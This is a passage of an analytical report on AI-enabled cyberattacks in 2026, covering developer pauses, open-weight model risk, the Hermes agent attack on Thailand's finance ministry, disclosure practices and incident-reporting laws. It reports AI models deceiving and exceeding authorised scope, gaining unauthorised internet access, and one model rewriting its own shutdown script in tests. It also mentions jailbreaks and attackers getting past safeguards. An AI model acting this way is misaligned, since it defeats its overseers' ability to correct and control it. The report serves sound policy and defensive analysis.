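| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests of unreleased models, summer | The three July incidents | No end date announced | – |
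| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding authorised scope | Permanent | None |
| OpenAI delays training its most powerful models, September | An internal model gained unauthorised internet access | – | – |
| Anthropic holds back general releases, announced in November | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Until the condition is met | Better misuse classifiers |
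| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model, announced in November | Need for more testing and stronger controls | – | Further testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November | A higher standard for alignment and weight security, with no incident | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security by January |
| Anthropic waits before using new frontier models to improve later ones, announced in November | Risk that AI systems will improve themselves without human control | 14 days for each model | End of the waiting period |

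## Open-weight models and the limits of restricting access

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every user. No developer could do that to an open-weight model, because users can run their own copies. Similarly, the autumn's pauses and delays affect only the companies that adopt them, and an attacker can download another company's model.

### Where a banned attacker can go

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the monitoring and bans described earlier. That leaves mainly the model's trained refusals, which offer little protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards on two leading open models did little to hinder testing.

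Some people rent open models from a hosting company instead of running them on their own machines. The host could watch for misuse, but the developer can't count on every host to do so, and an attacker can change hosts or buy hardware.

The effect of a ban depends on how good the free alternative is. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open models had already closed the gap. Dennison, an executive whose company has access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, told SC Magazine UK that it was a misconception that such restrictions contained the broader risk.

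Attackers' behaviour suggests that hosted models still had an advantage in the summer. Criminals in Anthropic's September cases worked hard to steal access keys, and one tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, even though free models were available all that time. Stolen keys save a thief the cost of computing, but a criminal who saw no difference in quality would have had less reason to risk stealing them.

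### The gap in 2026

AISI matches each open model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. It uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to work for someone with ten years' security experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The other is a set of attacks on practice networks, including the 32-step attack on a simulated company that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April. Each model attempts that attack ten times.

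| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Company network | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

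AISI summarises this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, since DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

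The number of months a model lags behind others doesn't measure how much weaker it is. GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from before the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On the company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

If the gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched it. GLM-5.3's weights came out by about the start of September, roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI's summer figures don't cover GLM-5.3, and AISI had warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps.

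Other tests have found a smaller gap between open and closed models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Semgrep cautioned that its result came from one run on one dataset, with one class of flaw. Still, the gap could well be smaller for finding a flaw than for carrying out an intrusion, which takes many more steps.

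Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one run on AISI's company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but the extra runs help only if that model's failures are partly due to chance.

### The attack on Thailand's finance ministry

In July 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found three folders that an attacker had left open on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes 585 files, including stolen credentials, malicious software and scripts written for the ministry's internal systems. The attacker had compromised several of those systems, but the researchers couldn't tell how the attacker first got in.

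Some files came from Hermes, an open-source agent made by Nous Research. The operator had turned off Hermes's requests for approval. The agent looked for ways to gain more control over the ministry's machines and searched a folder from the Permanent Secretary's office that held personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io found no evidence that anyone copied the records out, and has low to medium confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese.

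The researchers conclude that Hermes largely drove the attack. But they describe only five files of the agent's results, and a person could have run the other tools by hand. The Thai evidence shows that an agent worked unattended inside a ministry, but it is much less clear how much of the whole operation the agent carried out than in the Mexican case, where investigators could count thousands of commands. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the attack.

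Neither account names the language model the attacker used. Hermes is a scaffold, and an open scaffold can send its requests to a closed model on a company's servers. If the attacker used it that way, an AI developer may have had a record of the intrusion and a chance to stop it. The case is therefore firm evidence that an attacker used open agent software, but not that the attacker used an open-weight model.

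*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions the Thai case alongside JadePuffer, which it calls the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. The paper also notes that models small enough to run locally were too weak for autonomous penetration testing until recently, but that some have achieved competitive results in newer research.

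### Why the record is so thin

Public evidence on the misuse of closed models includes Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, detailed case reports and logs recovered by outsiders. The most direct official evidence on open-weight models comes from the British National Cyber Security Centre, which judged in November that open models or illegal resellers were partly to blame for the rise in attacks. It did not separate the two.

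When a model runs on an attacker's hardware, the developer has no records for investigators to search, and the commands that reach a victim's systems look the same whichever model wrote them. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. He told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that ransomware gangs could then find and use flaws "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find".

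That is a little overstated, because the agent still leaves logs on the attacker's machine and the intrusion leaves traces on the victim's. Hunt.io searched for other servers with publicly visible Hermes results and got 575 hits. Hermes is widely used, so most of these may be unrelated to crime. But such finds depend on attackers' mistakes, so one would expect few documented cases whether few or many attackers used open models.

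### Black October

In October 2026 a series of serious software flaws became public within days of each other, and people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), word of them leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers brought the fix forward to the 21st. They rated the flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

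GitLab, a widely used system for storing and managing code, also had two flaws of maximum severity within weeks of each other, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026). The second affected versions released over 12 years, The Hacker News reported in *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

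The evidence for AI's role in this is clearest for PHP. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that two security firms, Calif and Wiz, each found the flaws using leading AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. So in that case, AI's contribution was to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Silcock, a software developer who disclaims expertise in security, also reports that attackers were exploiting the flaws by the time the fix came out.

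Black October is evidence that AI can expose dangerous flaws faster than people are ready to fix them. Because both models are closed and defenders were using them, it is not evidence that attackers found these flaws with open-weight models. It does give some idea of what criminals might find once equally capable models are free to download, and criminals would have no reason to warn PHP's developers first.

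### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has long argued that people exaggerate the dangers of open models. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open model as strong as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because the threat was more concrete. A few weeks before Black October, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been out for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He expected more incidents from such models, but an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in danger.

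On 30 October Lambert said he still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He now expected a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not disaster. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

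His original argument has a gap unrelated to the October flaws. He used a model released around September to judge what would have happened in April, but by September Project Glasswing's partners had had several months to find and fix flaws. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced software without many of those fixes. If the world coped with GLM-5.3, the partners' head start may be part of the reason.

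A quiet month is also weak evidence because so little use of open-weight models is visible. The break-ins in Mexico began in December but became public only in late February, even though they involved closed models whose developers could check their records. The rise in attacks that Britain reported in November began in September, around when GLM-5.3 came out. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Lambert had expected some increase anyway. But "fine" is so broad that almost nothing short of a catastrophe would count against it.

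### DeepSeek's release thresholds

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but required separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. A model could therefore be approved for online use but not for the release of its weights.

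DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) describes three tiers that DeepSeek would apply to each risk separately.

| Tier | The model's ability | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety assessments |
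| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best hosted models | Extra risk analysis, strict mitigations and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the best hosted models | Remaining risk is well short of DeepSeek's red lines, and committee approval |

DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service, because downloaded copies don't include them. In an evaluation a week earlier, Concordia AI, which evaluates AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

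The tiers are based on marginal risk, so a model's tier can change when a competitor releases something. A DeepSeek model in L2 would drop to L1 the day another company published stronger weights, though it would be just as dangerous as before. If several developers used the same rule, each could cite the others' releases to justify relaxing its own checks. The red lines are meant to be the fixed limit, so their effectiveness depends on how precisely DeepSeek defines them and who decides whether a model is near one.

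An ethics committee makes that decision. It has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### The House chairmen and Chinese models

American politicians have concentrated on a different risk, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on the practice. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairmen consider their use a security risk and warn that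 removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

A procurement ban might protect the organisations that obey it from hidden faults in a model they depend on. It would not stop attackers from using the same model, because procurement rules don't apply to them. The chairmen's other proposal, to support American open models, could even make misuse easier, since attackers could download a strong American model as readily as a Chinese one. Congress could attach release thresholds to any such support, which would at least make it compatible with limiting misuse.

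### Delay and faster patching

A delay would affect only when a model's weights are published, while a threshold would determine whether they are published at all. A delay could suit a company that earns money from its hosted service first. In practice, there is already some gap between hosted release and the release of weights. In July, AISI was waiting to test Kimi K3 because its developer had announced that the weights would be released at the end of the month.

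If every leading open-weight developer waited three months longer, the gap AISI measured would grow to 7 to 10 months, about what it was in 2025. If only one waited, attackers would use the next best model. The extra time would help only if people used it to fix vulnerabilities. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about three flaws a day from those Anthropic had reported. At that rate, they would patch about 300 more in three months, out of a backlog of almost 4,500. Funding maintainers would make a delay much more useful.

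Faster patching helps regardless of which model the attacker uses and requires no agreement with China, but the pace needed is daunting. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may have only hours to act once a flaw becomes public, and that Microsoft fixed at least 600 flaws in July, a record. In September, attackers began exploiting a GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

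Some systems have no patch to install. PHP's developers fix only the four most recent branches. A count in October found about 884,000 internet-facing machines that reported an older branch, 59 percent of those that reported a version. Their owners have to upgrade to a newer branch, pay someone else to maintain the old one or take the machine offline. Small organisations put this off because it is expensive, and using AI to find flaws faster doesn't reduce that expense.

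### The case for openness

Defenders need strong models too, but the access programmes described earlier leave out many defenders. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can obtain, instead of leaving those abilities with a few rich companies. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, where it can keep its data private and the supplier can't change or withdraw the model.

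In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch, called this a clear example of open models making defence easier, and accused the makers of closed models of lobbying to hamper their competitors. A defender's agent also has to resist hijacking, because it must read material that an attacker may have planted. CAISI, an American government testing body, found that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2.

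One critic, Papadatos, told The Next Web that the lesson was overstated. A single incident shows that an open model was useful, but not that a closed one wouldn't have been. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in arguing for open models, since it runs a platform for sharing them, just as closed developers have a commercial interest in arguing against them.

Supporters of open models can fairly reply that people can get harmful help from closed models too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But their developers can fix those weaknesses for every user at once. A stronger argument for openness is that restricting access leaves some people out. A developer could address much of that problem by openly releasing models below a fixed level of hacking ability and offering stronger ones cheaply to a wide range of verified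 defenders. Some people would still depend on a foreign company's approval, which is a real drawback.

Others would wait. Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues for less focus on denying attackers access to the best models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but doesn't think an immediate ban is worth the effort. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would leave time to see a danger coming and prepare. AISI's measurements suggest that the lead is already slightly shorter and has been shrinking. Waiting for clear proof of harm is also riskier with open weights than with a hosted model, because a rule adopted afterwards could apply only to later releases.

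## How misuse is disclosed when no law requires it

Companies that run models on their own servers have records of misuse that open-weight developers lack, and they mostly decide for themselves how much to tell the public.

### From detection to publication

Usually, an automated system flags an account or an outsider sends a tip. Investigators then look for related accounts, and the company bans the accounts, warns victims and the authorities, and may later publish a report. For instance, after finding the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic banned their accounts and worked with governments, other companies and victims to limit the damage. It also banned the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007, then added monitoring to catch related accounts.

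The September report also describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic found through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic explains how it found each propaganda case but rarely does so for intrusion cases, so readers usually can't tell whether a classifier, an employee or a victim detected an intrusion first.

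The companies also have a lot of discretion over whom to tell. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and partners "where appropriate", and OpenAI uses the same phrase. It would be more informative if they reported how many victims they warned and how quickly. Victims may not find out any other way, since none of the three organisations that Claude broke into during tests had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic tried to contact them.

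### What the three companies publish

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) comes closest to a regular series, with five editions between 5 November 2025 and 16 November 2026. It covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' AI tools. For the May edition, Google also drew on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that helps organisations after a breach. Google can therefore learn about an intrusion from the victim even if the attacker never used Gemini.

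OpenAI has reported on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One group of accounts in that report used ChatGPT to help with phishing and write scripts. But none of the three threat reports that OpenAI published in 2026 includes a case of intrusion. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, mainly covers scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two Chinese influence campaigns, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian and an Iranian one.

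Attackers used OpenAI's models in that period, in both the Mexican breach and the OALABS case. OpenAI told the press that it had banned accounts over the Mexican breach. It also discloses some incidents outside its threat reports, and its *Security* page lists August posts about the Hugging Face break-in and about outside tests of its models. The companies may have chosen to publish different cases, so their threat reports alone don't show that intruders preferred Claude.

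| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest threat report | September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Frequency | Four reports in 18 months, plus the June study | Every four months in 2026, plus separate posts | About every three months |
| Whose models | Its own | Its own | Its own and other companies' |
| What it counts | Banned accounts, attackers, organisations targeted | Networks of accounts | Attackers and campaigns, with no overall total |
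| Indicators of compromise | Public for five of the six groups in its intrusion cases | No list in the June report | For registered users |

The entry on Google's indicators comes from iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, which describes the February edition.

The companies' totals can't be compared, because one attacker might have ten accounts that OpenAI would count as a single network. For influence campaigns, Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far content spreads, but they have no shared scale for intrusions. Anthropic's 100-point risk score comes closest, but only Anthropic has applied it, and only to its own users.

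### Who found the main intrusions

| Intrusion | Discovered by | Activity ended | First published | Evidence released | Had the developer acted first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and blackmail, at least 17 organisations | Anthropic | Not stated | August 2025 | Anthropic's account | Yes |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Anthropic | About late September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic's account, with indicators shared privately | Yes |
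| Mexican government | Gambit Security | Mid-February 2026 | Late February 2026 | Findings from the attacker's logs | Not shown |
| At least 14 companies, by a novice | OALABS Research | Not stated | June 2026 | Findings from more than 1,000 session logs | Not reported |
| Thai finance ministry | Hunt.io | Not stated | 2026 | Description of 585 files | Model unknown |
| Russian espionage, including hotel Wi-Fi attacks | Microsoft and Anthropic | By August 2026, on Claude | July 2026, by Microsoft | Both companies' accounts, and Anthropic's indicators | Order unclear |
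| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | By August 2026, on Claude | September 2026, by Anthropic | Anthropic's account and indicators | Accounts banned, dates not given |
| Credential theft in under six hours | Google | Not stated | 8 September 2026 | Google's account | Model not named |
| CyberXero | SOCRadar | Not stated | Autumn 2026 | Findings from exposed logs | Not reported |

Attackers used Claude Code in the Mexican breach, the OALABS case and the CyberXero campaign. Anthropic has not shown that it stopped the attacker in any of these cases before outsiders found the evidence. In the first two, safeguards refused or blocked individual requests, but those warnings do not seem to have led to a review of the whole account. One of these two attackers used two companies' models and the other used a stolen installation, so the history of a single account may also have looked less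 alarming than the intrusion was.

Anthropic may have banned some of these attackers without saying so. It banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year and has described only a few of them as cases. If developers disclosed whether they had already banned the attacker behind each intrusion that outsiders uncover, readers could estimate how many intrusions developers miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that outsiders found 20 intrusions in a year and the developer had already caught 15 of them. That suggests the developer catches about three quarters of all intrusions. If it caught 60 that year, there would have been about 80 in total, including 15 that nobody found. The real total would probably be higher, because careless attackers are easier for both developers and outsiders to find.

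### Detail, delay and blame

Publishing more detail helps defenders, but can also help imitators. In September, Google warned that the publicity and apparent success of one criminal group's malicious software would probably encourage others to copy it (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). The group had also released the software for anyone to use. Anthropic found that the method it described in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its report may have given some of them the idea, but they didn't need the report, because anyone could download attack frameworks with much of the same scaffolding.

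Some details are much safer to publish than others. Defenders can search their own records for an attacker's network addresses, and an imitator learns almost nothing from them. A description of the attacker's scaffold helps imitators more than defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic described the scaffold in general terms and kept indicators such as network addresses private, when arguably it should have published the indicators and withheld the description. There is good reason to delay publishing indicators, though, because attackers who see their addresses on a public list will change them.

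The same concern justifies some delay. If a company publishes before it has finished banning accounts, the attackers can delete evidence or switch to accounts it hasn't found. Anthropic published its account of the Chinese campaign about seven weeks after the bans. It took longer to report on the lone hacktivist, who attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026 and first appeared in a report that September. Private warnings can reach known victims much sooner, but they don't help victims the company hasn't identified.

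A periodic report would come too late to protect the other targets of a short campaign. In its four-day campaign against AI companies, GTG-50020 found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. A warning after the first success might have protected some of the other companies if it had reached them within hours.

The company that reports the most misuse can also attract the most blame. MITRE's public catalogue lists the Chinese operation as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign", after the company that exposed it. If customers and politicians judge developers by the number of incidents they have heard about, a company can improve its reputation by not reporting misuse.

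Aviation offers a partial solution. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that European rules on aviation incidents combine a duty to report with protection from punishment and the removal of identifying details. Anonymity would be harder in AI, because so few companies run leading models that a description of the model might identify the developer. Protection from punishment would be easier to copy, though it should not cover a company that ignored obvious misuse.

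### The charge of advertising

Critics of Anthropic's November report called it marketing, and they repeated the charge when the next report came out. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* describes accusations that AI companies are generating panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic had again said things "that cannot be verified".

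The companies mix warnings with sales. On the day of its November threat report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a defence product that uses Gemini. Three of the nine posts on OpenAI's security page from 4 August to 30 September promote its Daybreak products. Some of the benefits companies claim are also impossible to test. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says its discovery of an exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI "may have prevented" a wide-scale attack.

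A company's interests can also affect which cases it publishes. In June OpenAI devoted half of a threat report to accounts that blamed data centres for high electricity bills, although their posts attracted little attention. OpenAI said the campaign mattered because it revealed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. That is a reasonable justification, but OpenAI also depends on data centres. In September it blamed people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival, for parts of a campaign to train another model on the answers of OpenAI's models. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

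Anthropic answers that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and that its findings can help other developers recognise the same patterns. The content of its September report is a stronger defence against the suggestion that these disclosures are advertising, since an account of a month of hacking on stolen keys is unlikely to attract businesses that might buy access to Claude.

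A report can be accurate and still serve as advertising, so a more useful test is whether outsiders could catch a false claim in it. That would be easier for the September cases with public indicators than for Anthropic's November report, and much easier than for OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot.

### Shared catalogues and private exchange

Public catalogues describe scattered cases in a common format. MITRE's entry on the Chinese campaign breaks it down into 26 techniques and variants, which a security team can compare with what it already detects. Almost all are ordinary hacking steps, such as scanning a network or testing stolen passwords, and one is obtaining an AI tool. The entry shows defenders what happened at each step, but not how much of the planning the agent did.

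The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles by incident and sorts the incidents by industry, type of harm and the people affected. AI software writes the summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The summary of the Mexican breach gives January 2026 as the end of the theft, but Gambit found that it continued until mid-February. The summary also omits who discovered the breach and whether a developer had already acted. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but a rising count of incidents may partly reflect more news coverage.

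Developers also exchange information privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so a single developer may see only part of an intrusion. In the Mexican case, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have understood the intrusion better with the other's records.

A simple identifier can be enough to connect such records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that, in one of its October 2025 cases, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Developers could compare identifiers like this without sharing whole conversations. They would need to check each match, because a shared blocklist could lock the owner of a stolen account out of several services at once.

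### What experts want in a report

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report about an AI agent should contain, and drew up a list of 17 elements. Six describe what the agent read, wrote and was free to do, seven describe its tools and permissions, and four describe how it worked with other agents.

The list repeatedly separates what the owner designed from what happened. For example, an agent's designer may let it act alone, while its user approves every step. A report should therefore state how much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent had during the incident. It should make the same distinction for the agent's tools and the other agents it could call on.

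The paper covers incidents that harm an agent's own security, such as when a stranger plants instructions that hijack it. It suggests that the description of the agent might also work for incidents that an AI system caused, and cites the cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies. It does not develop a version for misuse, where the agent does what its user wants and the victim is someone else, but many of the elements would still be useful.

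| Element | What it would show in a misuse case |
|---|---|
| Message histories | What the attacker asked for and which steps the agent proposed |
| Autonomy during the incident | Which steps a person approved |
| Tools the agent used | Which commands it ran and what came back |
| Chain of delegation | Which person or agent gave each order |
| Agents that took part | How the scaffold divided the work |
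| Login tokens | Whether the attacker was using somebody else's access |

The first four would have settled much of the argument over Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent, because readers could have seen who chose each step. The limits a designer sets matter less in a misuse case, because an attacker can remove them.

The list describes only the agent, so a report on misuse would need to include more, such as the victims and their losses, any requests the safeguards blocked, and the dates on which the developer noticed the attacker, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Often no single organisation could supply all of this, because the developer has the conversations, the scaffold is on the attacker's machine, and the victim knows what was lost.

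Some of the evidence should stay private, because a full message history could show imitators how to carry out the attack and might contain the victim's stolen data. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from what it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for the public, people trying to reproduce the incident, and courts. To protect privacy, they would use fixed categories instead of free text in standard reports. They also warn that attackers who know what a report records may design attacks that don't show up in it.

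The experts leave open which elements should be compulsory, partly because of the paperwork. Recording every element for all 832 accounts in Anthropic's June study would take more than 14,000 entries, so developers would need a much shorter form for routine bans.

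## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

The European Union has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws set a very high threshold. The espionage campaign by the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, the breach of the Mexican government and the novice's break-ins at 14 companies would almost certainly all have fallen below it. The European rules might have covered all three, depending on how an unsettled point is interpreted.

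### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers have to report any "critical safety incident", but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework.

Developers must report four kinds of incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. A criminal's intrusion would realistically fit only the fourth.

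An intrusion qualifies only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The developer's model must "materially contribute" to that harm. The model must also have carried out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it.

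The law's definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, no matter who does the rest of the work. A model that coached a person through an equally destructive cyberattack would fall outside the definition, because the person would be carrying out the attack.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The states differ mainly in their deadlines. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025), New York's governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won a 72-hour deadline that also covers reasonably suspected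 incidents.

In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* mentions these fines only for large developers, so it seems that smaller developers must report but would not face the same fines for failing to do so.

The public will see very little of what developers report, because all three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California can share them with legislators and the governor, though trade secrets may be removed first (CalMatters, 2025). California must also produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

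### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to be in this category. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act's requirement that providers of these models report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

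The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a company five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack, to which its model contributed "directly or indirectly". The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The code sets no minimum for victims or dollar losses, and the model need not have acted alone. The first report can be incomplete, but the company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain how anyone got past the company's safeguards.

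The Act, however, defines a serious incident by its consequences. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists these consequences, which include serious harm to property and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not a cyberattack as such. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own wording. A developer could therefore argue that a break-in with none of the listed consequences isn't a serious incident, whatever the code says about cyberattacks. A regulator could answer that the code's drafters would hardly have set a deadline for reporting cyberattacks if they didn't expect anyone to report them. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 doesn't settle the point because it covers a different set of AI systems.

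| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
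| Deadline for a cyberattack | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| When the clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | On reasonably believing that one occurred | On learning that the model was involved |

The state deadlines apply only to attacks that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

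### Scale of harm in the three intrusions

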